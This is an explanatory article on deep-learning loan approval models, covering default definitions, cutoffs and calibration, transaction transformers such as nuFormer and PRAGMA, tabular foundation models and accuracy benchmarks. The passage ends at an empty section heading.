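# Deep-learning loan approval models: accuracy, real-time scoring and fairness

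## What a loan approval model predicts, and how a prediction becomes a decision

A loan approval model estimates how likely an applicant is to fall seriously behind on payments, using what the lender knows on the day of the application. The lender uses the estimate to accept or refuse the application, and often to set the size and price of the loan. This practice, called credit scoring, took hold in American consumer lending in the 1970s and 1980s, when automated systems began to replace the judgment of individual loan officers (Zhao and Cochran, 2025, *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*). Those systems have relied mostly on logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical technique, and on the records of people's borrowing that credit bureaus collect from many lenders. Researchers tried neural networks on the problem in the mid-1990s and reported small gains on small datasets, according to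 the online textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Over the last several years, large banks and financial technology firms have led a broader move to machine learning.

### The default label

Before training such a model, its developers must decide what counts as a bad loan. Zhao and Cochran, of the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, built theirs from 424,546 records of people opening new credit accounts in 2018 and 2019. They marked a record as a default if, within 12 months, the account went 90 days or more past due, the lender wrote it off, the lender repossessed or foreclosed on the collateral, or the borrower included the debt in a bankruptcy. They counted every other record as repaid. About 2.3% of the records were defaults. The textbook chapter gives default rates of 2% to 10% for ordinary consumer lending to good credit risks, and 15% to 25% for credit cards or for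 borrowers with weak credit records, known as subprime borrowers.

The 90-day threshold for default is a convention. According to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019), banks commonly treated three missed payments as default long before international rules standardised the definition, and they knew little about what that choice cost them. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, now counts a borrower as in default once a payment is more than 90 days late or the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely, though national supervisors may extend the 90 days to 180 for some consumer products. According to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), European guidelines add further triggers, such as restructuring a troubled loan in a way that costs the lender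 at least 1% of the loan's present value.

The time window matters as much as the line. Most developers choose between 12 and 24 months. They want a window long enough to capture 70% to 90% of eventual defaults, but a longer window requires older loans and includes more defaults caused by events after the application, which no model could have foreseen. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), an early deep-learning study, used eight quarters, the same window as the most widely used credit scores. All these models output a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower will default within the chosen window. A PD of 5% over 12 months therefore indicates a riskier borrower than a PD of 5% over 24 months.

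A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so those applicants have no label under any definition of default. Zhao and Cochran's data leave out anyone whom every lender turned away. Some developers ignore the problem. Others use reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. They train a model on accepted applicants, use it to estimate a PD for each refused one, and add the refused applicants to the data based on those estimates. In one version, each refused applicant enters twice, as a defaulter with a weight equal to the estimated PD and as a repayer with the remaining weight. Whether reject inference works is still disputed, because few lenders have tested it by lending to people they would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) simulated a lender making loans of $375 on average and estimated that allowing for refused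 applicants when evaluating models would add about $29 of profit per loan, while its method for correcting the training data would add about $3.

### The inputs

Lenders usually start with the credit bureau file, which records past payments, balances, the share of available credit in use, recent credit applications, debts in collection and bankruptcies. They use both the latest figures and the trends over the previous 24 months. The file can lag behind events by up to 45 days. The application form adds what the applicant reports, such as income, time in the current job, and whether they rent or own their home. For a secured loan, the value of the collateral also matters.

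Bank transactions are the newer source. They show wages, rent payments and empty accounts, much of which never reaches a credit bureau, but they come as raw lists of payments with no standard summary. Zhao and Cochran turned them into 1,976 variables, including the number of days since the last overdraft and the ratio of recurring debt payments to income. They used only information from before the month in which the new account opened, because later data can contain signs of the default the model is supposed to predict and make it look misleadingly accurate in testing.

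### Three families of model

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula PD = 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of −3 gives a PD of 4.7%. If a recent missed payment adds 1 to the total, the PD rises to 11.9%. Lenders often present the weights as a scorecard, a table that awards points for each answer or entry in the file, so a clerk could in principle work out the score by hand. Developers deliberately keep these models small. Zhao and Cochran's versions with bank data typically used 10 to 20 bank-account variables. For models using the full bureau file, they built separate scorecards for different kinds of borrower, because the factors that predict trouble after a bankruptcy differ from those that predict it for borrowers with a clean record.

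Gradient-boosted models are built from decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions (is more than 80% of the available credit in use? was there a missed payment in the last six months?) that ends in a number. One tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds up many, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Zhao and Cochran used XGBoost, a popular program for this, and their model using only bureau data contained 1,414 trees, each up to seven questions deep. Nobody can check such a sum by hand, but the model can pick up combinations that a scorecard misses unless its developer thought to include them. For example, a high card balance may mean little in a long clean record but a lot after recent missed payments.

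A neural network passes the inputs through successive layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. The last layer's weighted sum goes through the formula used in logistic regression, so a network without the layers in between is a logistic regression. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the PDs closer to the labels. Networks can also work directly on text or sequences of transactions, whereas trees need this material condensed into a table first. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient-boosted trees have long been the strongest benchmark for data already in tables, and that logistic regression remains the reference model for regulators and much of the industry. In the paper's own comparison, though, the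 newest pretrained networks performed best on average.

### From PD to cutoff, loan size and price

A PD does not decide anything until the lender sets it against money. Take a $10,000 one-year loan that earns the lender $2,000 if the borrower repays and loses it $6,000 if the borrower defaults. For an applicant with a PD of *p*, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × $2,000 − p × $6,000 = $2,000 − $8,000p,

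which reaches zero at a PD of 25%. At 10% the lender expects to make $1,200, and at 30% it expects to lose $400. The general rule is that the break-even PD equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A lender with no other constraint would put its cutoff, the PD above which it refuses, at that point.

The cutoff depends on both the gain from a repaid loan and the loss from a default. If the lender recovers more from defaulters and loses only $3,000, it breaks even at $2,000/$5,000, or 40%. If competition cuts the gain to $1,000 while the loss stays at $6,000, it breaks even at about 14%. Bankers call the unrecovered share of a debt the loss given default, and it can matter as much as the PD. The small loans in *Fighting Sampling Bias* carry 17.33% interest on average. At that rate, a lender breaks even at a PD of roughly 30% if it loses half of what a defaulter owes, and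 at roughly 15% if it loses everything.

Lenders have reasons to set a stricter cutoff than break-even. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) assumes that a lender who refuses an applicant lends the money to another customer of average risk. If funds are limited and the average applicant for the $10,000 loan has a PD of 10%, lending to that other customer earns an expected $1,200, and only applicants with a PD below 10% would earn the lender more. Margins on mainstream credit are also far thinner than in the example. Zhao and Cochran simulated cutoffs of 3% for lenders to prime borrowers (those with good scores), 5% for near-prime and 7% for subprime. With a $6,000 loss, a break-even PD of 3% corresponds to a gain of only about $186 per repaid loan. Their simulation treats every repaid loan as equally profitable and every default as equally costly, but both vary in real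 portfolios. For example, a card issuer that earns most of its money from interest may prefer near-prime customers who carry a balance to safer ones who pay in full each month.

Loan size and price are separate decisions, though they often draw on the same estimate. Card issuers commonly set the credit limit using both the bureau score and income. To set the price, lenders sort borrowers into bands. *Credit Scores* (2024) describes five bands, from deep subprime to super prime, as critical for both limits and interest rates. Price also affects approval. If the lender in the example charges enough to earn $3,000, its break-even PD rises to 33%, so it can accept an applicant it would refuse at a lower interest rate. However, the higher rate makes instalments larger and harder to pay, which may raise the applicant's PD.

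### Ranking and calibration

Developers judge a PD model on ranking and calibration, and a model can be good at either without the other. AUC measures ranking as the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher PD than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The conventional credit score in Zhao and Cochran's test data had an AUC of about 0.87. Calibration is how closely predicted default rates match observed ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the applicants with a PD of 10% should default.

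Suppose 300 people apply for the $10,000 loan, in three groups of 100. A lender can choose between model A, which is calibrated, and model B, whose PDs are all half of what they should be.

| Group of 100 applicants | Defaults | PD from model A | PD from model B | Lender's profit if it approves the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5 | 5% | 2.5% | $160,000 |
| Medium risk | 20 | 20% | 10% | $40,000 |
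| High risk | 40 | 40% | 20% | −$120,000 |

Both models rank the groups in the same order, so they have the same AUC, 0.73 (counting ties as half). But with a cutoff of 25%, a lender using model A approves the low-risk and medium-risk groups and makes $200,000, while a lender using model B approves everyone and makes $80,000. Conversely, a model that gives all 300 applicants a PD of 21.7%, the overall default rate, is calibrated on average but has an AUC of 0.5.

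Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. In the example, doubling model B's outputs is enough. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) includes a proof that rescaling predictions without changing their order cannot improve AUC, so a lender can fix calibration after training but needs better data or a better model to improve ranking. Some common training methods make recalibration necessary. Only about one in 45 records in Zhao and Cochran's data was a default, so they weighted the records during training as if one in four were. A model trained this way produces PDs that are far too high, and the researchers recalibrated theirs against observed defaults before simulating approvals.

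Good calibration overall can also hide errors that cancel out between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a financial technology lender and reconstructed its risk model. The reconstruction was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but substantially underestimated default among Black borrowers.

### Score, policy rules and decision

The score, the lender's policy rules and the final decision are separate, though people often refer to all three as "the algorithm" when someone is turned down. The score is the model's output, either the probability of default (PD) or a rescaled version of it, such as the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850 with higher numbers for safer borrowers. Policy rules are conditions that the lender imposes outside the model. The final decision depends on the score cutoff, the policy rules and sometimes a human reviewer.

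The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises banks, and its manual for examiners describes how a bank can use scores to decide on loans (*Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, 2024, with text dating from 2007). The bank may automatically approve applications in one range of scores, automatically refuse those in another, and send the cases in between to a person. It may also apply rules separate from the score, for example to account for a bankruptcy on file. The manual uses the term "low-side override" when staff approve an applicant the system would have refused, and "high-side override" when they refuse one who passed.

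In the running example, the lender can still refuse an applicant with a PD of 8% because it refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, and it can approve another with a PD of 28% after a loan officer has looked at fresh proof of income. If many of a lender's refusals come from rules, replacing its scorecard with a neural network won't change those refusals. Because rules and loan officers also affect decisions, a list of approvals and refusals is poor evidence about the model unless it includes the scores.

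The same separation matters for fairness, since unequal outcomes can come from the score, a rule or an override. A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, whose use in lending decisions is restricted by law. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of such a characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the lender intended. It stopped being a ground for liability under the main US rule on credit discrimination on July 21, 2026 (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

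## How neural-network credit models are built

The three main neural-network designs for credit scoring differ in their input. A feed-forward network takes one row of a table, containing the same bureau and application data that a scorecard uses. A transaction model takes the customer's raw list of payments. A tabular foundation model takes the applicant's row together with the rows of many past borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows.

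Much of the public detail about how lenders use feed-forward networks and transaction models comes from Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, which combines the two. Nubank uses it to predict whether an existing customer would default if the bank raised their credit limit, so it already holds payment records for most of the people it scores. A lender assessing a new applicant would have to get those records from the applicant's own bank.

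### Feed-forward networks on table rows

Before nuFormer, Nubank scored customers with LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees, using 291 columns of data per customer. The columns include credit bureau scores and hand-made summaries such as average spending over a given period. A plain feed-forward network trained on the same columns ranked customers slightly worse than the trees did.

Part of the trouble is how numbers enter a network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which barely differs between a customer using 79% of a card limit and one using 81%. A tree can split at exactly 80% and give the two customers quite different probabilities of default. A large enough network could in theory approximate the same jump, but training often fails to find the necessary weights. In *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko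 (2022) found that networks do better if they first expand each number into an embedding, a list of numbers that is easier for the network to use.

Their periodic embedding passes a number *x* through sines and cosines at several frequencies *c*:

[sin(2πc₁x), …, sin(2πcₖx), cos(2πc₁x), …, cos(2πcₖx)]

When card use rises from 0.79 to 0.81, the sine at a frequency of 1 moves only from −0.97 to −0.93. At a frequency of 10, it moves from −0.59 to +0.59, a difference that the next layer can easily detect. The higher frequency is not enough on its own, because its values repeat every 0.1, so 0.79 and 0.89 produce the same value. The network therefore needs a mix of frequencies, which it adjusts during training along with its other weights. Nubank uses 48 frequencies per number, then a small layer that condenses the results into eight values.

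Gorishniy and colleagues also tested a way of encoding numbers that is easier to read. It divides a number's range into bins and records how much of each bin the value fills. With four equal bins from 0 to 100%, using 60% of a card's limit becomes [1, 1, 0.4, 0]. This also worked well, though the periodic version did better on average.

Plain networks are also inefficient at learning combinations of inputs, according to TensorFlow's *Deep & Cross Network (DCN)*, a tutorial for a machine-learning library. The natural way to express a combination, such as a high card balance after missed payments, is to multiply the inputs, and cross layers do this explicitly. In the notation of *T-JEPA* (2024), a study that uses the same layers, each one computes

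xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

where x₀ is the original list of inputs, xₗ is the output of the previous layer, Wₗ and bₗ are weights set in training, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose the inputs are card use *u* and missed payments *m*. With a weight of 1 on *m* and 0 elsewhere, the first layer turns *u* into *um* + *u*, so the product is now available to the rest of the network. A second layer can multiply in a third input, and so on. Cross layers first appeared in *Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017). Nubank uses the later version from *DCN V2* (2020), a paper that found the original too limited for systems with billions of training examples.

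The table shows how these changes affected Nubank's results. The researchers tuned each model separately and published only relative changes in AUC. If LightGBM's AUC were 0.80, a −0.44% change would lower it to about 0.7965.

| Network, trained on table columns only | AUC relative to LightGBM |
|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward network | −0.44% |
| Plain network with periodic embeddings | −0.23% |
| Cross layers | −0.09% |
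| Cross layers with periodic embeddings | +0.06% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | +0.08% |

Cross layers may account for only part of the improvement shown in the table, because the researchers also changed how they prepared the data for that model. They took logarithms of the numbers and gave each category its own embedding. The penalty in the last row helps because it discourages the network from memorising its training data, which embeddings make easier by widening the input and adding weights.

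A lead of 0.08% is a tie for practical purposes, and it might not carry over to another lender. Braithwaite and colleagues cite a comparison of 19 models on 176 datasets in which every model came first on at least one dataset and last on at least one other. A tie was enough for Nubank because a neural network, unlike trees, can be trained together with a transaction model.

### Turning a payment into tokens

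Transaction models eliminate most of the hand-made summaries. They use a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, which processes a sequence of tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary. In a chatbot the tokens are words and pieces of words, but a bank has to decide how to represent a payment as tokens.

Suppose a customer spends 62.50 reais at a bakery on Friday, March 14, 2025, and the bank records the description "PADARIA SOL". Nubank's scheme turns the payment into the following tokens (the payment, the bin number and the split of the description are invented).

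| Part of the payment | Possible tokens | Tokens for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 2 | Money out |
| Amount | 21 bins | Bin 9 |
| Month | 12 | March |
| Day of the month | 31 | 14 |
| Weekday | 7 | Friday |
| Description | Pieces of text | PAD, ARIA, SOL |

A separator token divides each payment from the next. Byte-pair encoding splits the text into pieces, using a vocabulary built from the most common letter combinations. It can represent any description, including one from a new shop.

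Nubank considered two simpler schemes, which Braithwaite and Udagawa describe on the bank's engineering blog. The first gives every distinct combination of description, date and amount its own token, which would require an enormous vocabulary and leave the model unable to handle payments that were not in its training data. The second writes each payment out as ordinary text, including field names, and uses about 55 tokens per payment, compared with an average of about 14 under Nubank's scheme. Using fewer tokens matters because the computation in a transformer's central operation grows with the square of their number. nuFormer takes at most 2,048 tokens, which is enough for roughly 146 payments under Nubank's scheme or 37 as plain text.

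This saving loses some detail, because the model cannot distinguish between two amounts in the same bin. The scheme also has no token for the year or the time of day, so the model has to infer how much time has passed from the order of the dates.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and joint training

The first stage of training uses no information about defaults. The network looks up an embedding for each token and passes the embeddings through 24 layers. Each layer updates every token's embedding with a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, using weights that depend on the tokens. The network then assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so it is 1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.1 for a probability of 0.9.

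To predict the next token well, the network has to learn a customer's habits, such as when wages arrive and what usually follows. This training needs no hand-labelled data, so Nubank could train on about 500 billion tokens. It chose forward prediction partly because credit risk also concerns the future. In early experiments reported on its blog, the forward-predicting model did better than one that fills in hidden tokens, but its input sequences were also eight times as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction direction.

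Fine-tuning then trains the network to predict default. The researchers feed the embedding of the last token, the only one computed from the whole history, to a small feed-forward network that outputs a score. Each training label records whether the customer was 65 days late on a payment six months after the date of the score. To save memory, the researchers freeze the pretrained weights and add small trainable matrices beside them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix, Nubank's setting means training about 131,000 new parameters instead of about a million existing ones.

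The payments don't contain everything the bank knows. Bureau scores, for example, come from elsewhere, so the researchers still had to bring in the 291 columns. They compared three ways to do it:

- Early fusion takes embeddings from the pretrained transformer, before it has learned anything about default, and gives them to gradient-boosted trees as extra columns.
- Late fusion fine-tunes the transformer on defaults first, then trains a separate model on its embeddings and the 291 columns.
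- Joint fusion trains everything at once. The cross-layer network condenses the 291 columns into an embedding, the transformer does the same for the payments, and a final feed-forward network turns the pair into a score.

Trees cannot take part in joint fusion because they have no useful gradients. To train a network, a program calculates how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. To adjust the transformer, it must calculate how the final score responds to a tiny change in the payment embedding. Suppose a tree splits on whether one number in that embedding exceeds 0.3. If the number moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the customer stays in the same branch and gets the same score, so the gradient is zero. At 0.3 the score jumps, so no gradient exists. The program therefore cannot determine which way to move the transformer's weights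 in either case. A neural network's output changes gradually with its inputs, so the program can calculate gradients through it and use them to adjust the transformer.

Joint fusion raised AUC by 1.25% relative to the production trees, compared with 0.97% for late fusion. Late fusion gave the same 0.97% whether the top model was trees or the cross-layer network, which suggests that joint fusion's extra gain came from training the components together and had little to do with the choice of network. The comparison is not quite even, because the late-fusion transformer was trained to predict default on only 20% of the labelled rows.

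One joint training run on all 203 million labelled rows takes a week on eight high-end graphics processors. Nubank therefore froze the transformer while choosing the cross-layer network's settings, which it estimates reduced the computation needed for the search about a hundredfold.

### Which parts of nuFormer matter

The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove or shrink one part of a model to find out what it contributes. A transformer with 24 million weights beat the production trees by 0.37%, and one with 330 million beat them by 0.62%. Both were trained on 20 million labelled rows, about a tenth as many as the trees. The gain rose as the researchers lengthened the input history from 512 tokens to 1,024 and then 2,048, and it rose more for the larger model. Increasing the labelled rows from 5 million to 100 million had the same effect.

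A smaller experiment, with 10 million rows, removed one kind of input at a time. Relative to joint fusion, AUC fell by 0.96% without the payments and by 2.83% without the table columns. Early fusion, which used both but trained them separately, had an AUC 0.51% below joint fusion. So the hand-made columns still contributed more predictive power than the transformer. But some of those columns are summaries of payments, and the transformer had only about 81 payments per customer and no bureau score. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, nuFormer makes many of the hand-made payment summaries redundant, and the bank can drop 90% of the redundant ones without losing accuracy.

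Nubank draws on payments from three kinds of account or card, which it calls A, B and C, but adding more payments did not always help. In tests with early fusion, A and B together worked better than all three, apparently because records from C took up space in the limited sequence that more informative payments would have filled.

The special tokens mainly saved space. When the researchers gave the plain-text version and nuFormer about 30 payments each, the results were almost identical. They also tried Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models, in place of their own transformer. With 24 payments per customer, Qwen3's results fell between those of nuFormer with 18 and with 28. What Qwen3 had learned from general text seems to have made little difference, and it took 3.7 to 9 times as long to train.

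### PRAGMA's masked pretraining and profile encoder

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a transaction model that Revolut, a financial technology company based in London, pretrained on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries. Besides payments, the events include trades, messages from Revolut and taps inside the app.

PRAGMA learns by filling in blanks rather than predicting what comes next. During pretraining, the researchers hide 15% of individual tokens, 10% of whole events, and every value of 10% of the fields (all the amounts, for instance), and the network has to reconstruct them. If they hid the amount of the bakery payment, the network could use payments from both before and after March 14 to reconstruct it. When the network scores a customer, it uses no later data, because the history always stops at the date of the score.

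PRAGMA's tokens keep more of a record's structure. Each value comes with a token for its field, so the network can tell an amount from a balance. PRAGMA also includes the time t, in seconds, between each event and the latest one, compressed by the formula 8 ln(1 + t/8). A gap of one second becomes about 0.9, one day 74, and 30 days 102. The formula keeps fine detail for recent events without producing huge numbers for old ones. PRAGMA represents the hour, weekday and day of the month with sines and cosines like those in periodic embeddings, but with the frequencies fixed to the calendar.

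PRAGMA's network has three parts. An event encoder condenses each event into one embedding. A profile encoder does the same for facts about the customer, such as their plan, region and balance range. A history encoder then combines their outputs. The profile also includes the dates of milestones such as the first deposit, because PRAGMA keeps only a customer's latest 6,500 events and would otherwise lose those dates. PRAGMA learns from profile facts from the start of training, whereas nuFormer adds such facts only during fine-tuning.

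The profile encoder matters a great deal for credit scoring. In the smallest version of PRAGMA, with 10 million weights, including it raised AUC by 4.9% and PR-AUC by 31.8% in relative terms. PR-AUC measures how well a model picks out rare cases without many false alarms. This agrees with Nubank's finding that payments alone fall well short. Revolut and Nubank both publish only relative figures, so their results are hard to compare further.

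Revolut and Nubank got different results from outside language models. When Revolut used one to encode text fields such as payment descriptions, AUC for credit scoring rose by 2.8% and PR-AUC by 16.1%. Nubank had the language model process the entire payment as text, including amounts and dates. Revolut kept its own tokens for amounts and dates, which may explain why it benefited.

A transaction model can be smaller than this. Slope, which underwrites loans to businesses, has tens of millions of payments to train on rather than billions. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes Slope's model, which has 2.7 million weights and uses one token for each payment. For each of a business's customers and suppliers, the model predicts the number of days until the next payment, the size of that payment, and the probability that none will come within 200 days. Slope adds these predictions to its existing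 PD model as ordinary columns. Loan officers can interpret a prediction such as an 80% chance that a client will pay again, whereas nobody can interpret a single number in an embedding.

### Tabular foundation models

A lender can use a tabular foundation model without training it. The lender supplies a table of past loans with their outcomes, plus a row for the new applicant with the outcome left blank, and the model returns the applicant's probability of default (PD). The best-known models belong to the TabPFN series, now developed by Prior Labs.

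The developers train the model beforehand, mostly on invented data. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, describes how a program generates each table. The program draws a random graph of causes and effects, fills in the starting variables with random noise, and calculates every other variable from its causes using randomly chosen functions. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the outcome. The variables have no names or meanings, though a table might by chance resemble lending data, with something like income affecting something like debt, and both affecting something like default.

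The program splits each table into labelled rows, called the context, and rows with hidden outcomes, called queries. The network must predict the hidden outcomes from the context. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was pretrained on about 130 million invented tables. Because each table follows different rules, memorising one does not help with the others, so the network learns a general procedure for working out a table's rules from its labelled rows.

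In statistical terms, the network approximates this calculation:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

*D* is the table of past loans, *x* is the new applicant, *y* is the outcome, and φ is one possible set of rules connecting *x* to *y*. The formula averages the predictions of every possible set of rules, giving more weight to the sets that fit the past loans well. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the network learns to estimate it in a single pass.

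TabPFN-3 makes its prediction in three stages. It summarises how the values in each column are distributed, condenses each row into one embedding, and then compares the applicant's embedding with those of the past borrowers. For a yes-or-no question, the output is essentially a weighted average of past outcomes. Suppose the context holds three past borrowers, and the network weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by their similarity to the applicant. If only the second one defaulted, the PD is 30%. The network learns to judge similarity, which is the difficult part, during pretraining.

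Comparing rows with one another takes a lot of computation. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that the computation needed for a prediction grows with the square of the number of context rows, so doubling the number of past loans roughly quadruples the work. The original TabPFN could take only 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) gives a limit of a million rows for the latest version. That version also encodes each number with sines and cosines at learned frequencies, much like Nubank's network, and adds the number's rank within its column.

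Baesens and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy and calibration are assured only for data that the invented tables represent well, and borrowers may default in ways the program doesn't generate. Some developers have responded by pretraining partly or wholly on real tables. Time is another difficulty, because lenders use old loans to judge new applicants. The TabPFN-3.5 report used a benchmark that includes tests of this kind and found that tuned feed-forward networks still did best on data ordered in time. The gap closed when the researchers left out tables with more than 100,000 rows.

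Like tree-based models, tabular foundation models need payments summarized into columns first. They are therefore most useful to a lender with a modest table of past loans, while transaction models suit a lender with a huge store of raw payment records.

### Late labels, rare defaults and edited records

Lenders have to wait to see which customers default before they can label their training data. Nubank's labels take six months to mature, so a model it trained on December 1, 2026 could learn about default only from customers scored before about June 1. If the bank then used that model for a year, its newest examples would be 18 months old by the end. Revolut's credit task counts defaults over 12 months, which means a longer wait. The delay affects pretraining less, because predicting the next payment requires no label and can use last week's data. A tabular foundation model doesn't remove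 the delay, since the rows in its context need known outcomes too.

The delay worried Nubank's researchers because a transformer might rely on shop names or spending patterns specific to the training period. They tested nuFormer on the six months after its training data ended, and its lead over the tree-based models held steady. The bank continuously monitors its data for changes in single fields, such as descriptions, and in overall patterns, such as the number of payments per customer. The delay also slowed live experiments, so Nubank could not test every version of the model on real customers.

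Defaults are also rare. At the 2.3% rate in Zhao and Cochran's data, a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right 97.7% of the time. A training batch of 2,048 rows, the size Nubank uses, would contain about 47 defaults at that rate. A network with hundreds of millions of weights can easily memorise so few cases.

Pretraining helps because the network learns most of its weights from payments and needs data on defaults only for the last step. When Revolut trained the 100-million-weight version of PRAGMA on credit labels alone, the pretrained version had a 1.6% higher AUC and a 13.0% higher PR-AUC. Tabular foundation models are also pretrained on other data, and Baesens and colleagues found that their advantage over older methods was largest on small datasets and those with few defaults. Still, a context of 10,000 past loans with a 2.3% default rate includes only 230 defaulters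 for the model to compare an applicant with.

The easiest hazard to miss is that records can change after a transaction. A card payment may first appear as pending, then go through, and later be reversed, and the bank may update its amount, description or status along the way. If developers train on the records as they look today, the training data can include information from after the lending decision, even when every payment in it came before.

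Nubank found such a leak in its records of buy-now-pay-later purchases, which customers pay off in instalments. When a customer paid early, the system altered the timestamps of transactions already on file. An early payment in April could therefore change a date on a March record, leaving a sign in a training example dated March that the customer had money to spare in April. A hand-designed column for average monthly spending might never use the altered dates, but a transformer takes in the date of every payment and can learn from any pattern that predicts the label.

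The bank caught the problem with an automated system that compares current records with earlier snapshots and flags fields that have changed unexpectedly. It also reconstructs each customer's transactions as they stood on the date of the score, both for training and when the model is in use.

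## How accurate deep-learning credit models are

For years, published comparisons gave lenders little reason to choose a neural network for data already in tables. In 2021, Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, tested ten models on ten sets of retail loans, which ranged from 690 to 150,000 borrowers. They ranked the models on AUC and three other measures, including one that estimates profit. XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, came first. The table leaves out the four weakest models.

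| Model | Average rank (1 is best, 10 is worst) |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 3.1 |
| Random forest | 3.2 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 3.9 |
| Logistic regression | 3.9 |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 5.1 |

In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods and recommended random forests, which combine many separately grown decision trees, as the benchmark. Neural networks also did well in that comparison when the researchers counted the cost of errors. XGBoost's developers published it in 2016.

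Deeper networks ranked lower in the 2021 tests and took far more work to tune. The researchers tried 2,016 configurations of the five-layer network, compared with 108 of XGBoost. But the two best models, XGBoost and the one-layer network, performed similarly. Gunnarsson and colleagues estimated a 73% probability that their AUCs differed by less than 0.01. *Deep Learning vs. Gradient Boosting* (Schmitt, 2022) compared deep networks and boosted trees on three datasets and also found that boosted trees tended to do better and trained faster, though not in every case.

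These results are weak evidence about the networks lenders can use today. The 2021 networks had at most 20 units per layer, and seven of the ten datasets had fewer than 10,000 borrowers. Periodic embeddings and tabular foundation models came later.

### Tabular foundation models against boosted trees

Baesens and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, testing 33 methods on 14 datasets on borrower default. The datasets range from 1,000 to 532,428 records, with default rates from 6.7% to 40%. The researchers split each dataset into five parts and tested every method on each part after training it on the other four. They tuned the conventional models separately each time but used the tabular foundation models as released.

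The last column of the table restates AUC as the number of pairs the model ranks correctly out of 1,000, where each pair has one defaulter and one repayer.

| Model | Type | Average AUC | Correctly ordered pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 0.7644 | 764 |
| TabICLv2 | Tabular foundation model | 0.7597 | 760 |
| CatBoost | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.7496 | 750 |
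| T2G-Former | Network trained only on the lender's table | 0.7493 | 749 |
| LightGBM | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.7472 | 747 |
| Plain feed-forward network | Network trained only on the lender's table | 0.7399 | 740 |
| XGBoost | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.7253 | 725 |
| Logistic regression | Scorecard method | 0.7147 | 715 |

On average, TabPFN-3 orders about 14 or 15 more pairs per 1,000 correctly than CatBoost, and about 50 more than logistic regression. A few datasets with large gaps raise the average somewhat. On the median dataset, TabPFN-3 leads CatBoost by about 10 pairs per 1,000.

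TabPFN-3 led consistently, though, with a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets. The exception was Home Credit, a public dataset of 307,511 loans. Using a statistical test like the one from 2021, Baesens and colleagues estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3's AUC is more than 0.01 higher than CatBoost's, a 43% probability that the two models are practically equivalent, and essentially no chance that CatBoost is better by that much.

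The best network trained only on the lender's own data, T2G-Former, tied with CatBoost. Only recent pretrained networks did better. The original TabPFN had an AUC of 0.703, lower than logistic regression. Boosted-tree programs also differ in accuracy. CatBoost ranked 24 more pairs per 1,000 correctly than XGBoost, a larger gap than the one between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost. A lender that reports a big gain from switching to a neural network may therefore have started with a weak boosted-tree program.

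Some features of the benchmark make it hard to predict what a particular lender would gain. The researchers condensed very wide tables, including one with 2,986 columns, to at most 99 before giving them to any model, whereas a lender would normally give boosted trees the original columns. They also split the data without regard to time, so the tests don't show how well a model trained on old loans handles new applicants. Ignoring time may favour tabular foundation models, since tuned feed-forward networks did best on time-ordered data in Prior Labs' own tests of TabPFN-3.5.

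### Small datasets, rare defaults and underprediction

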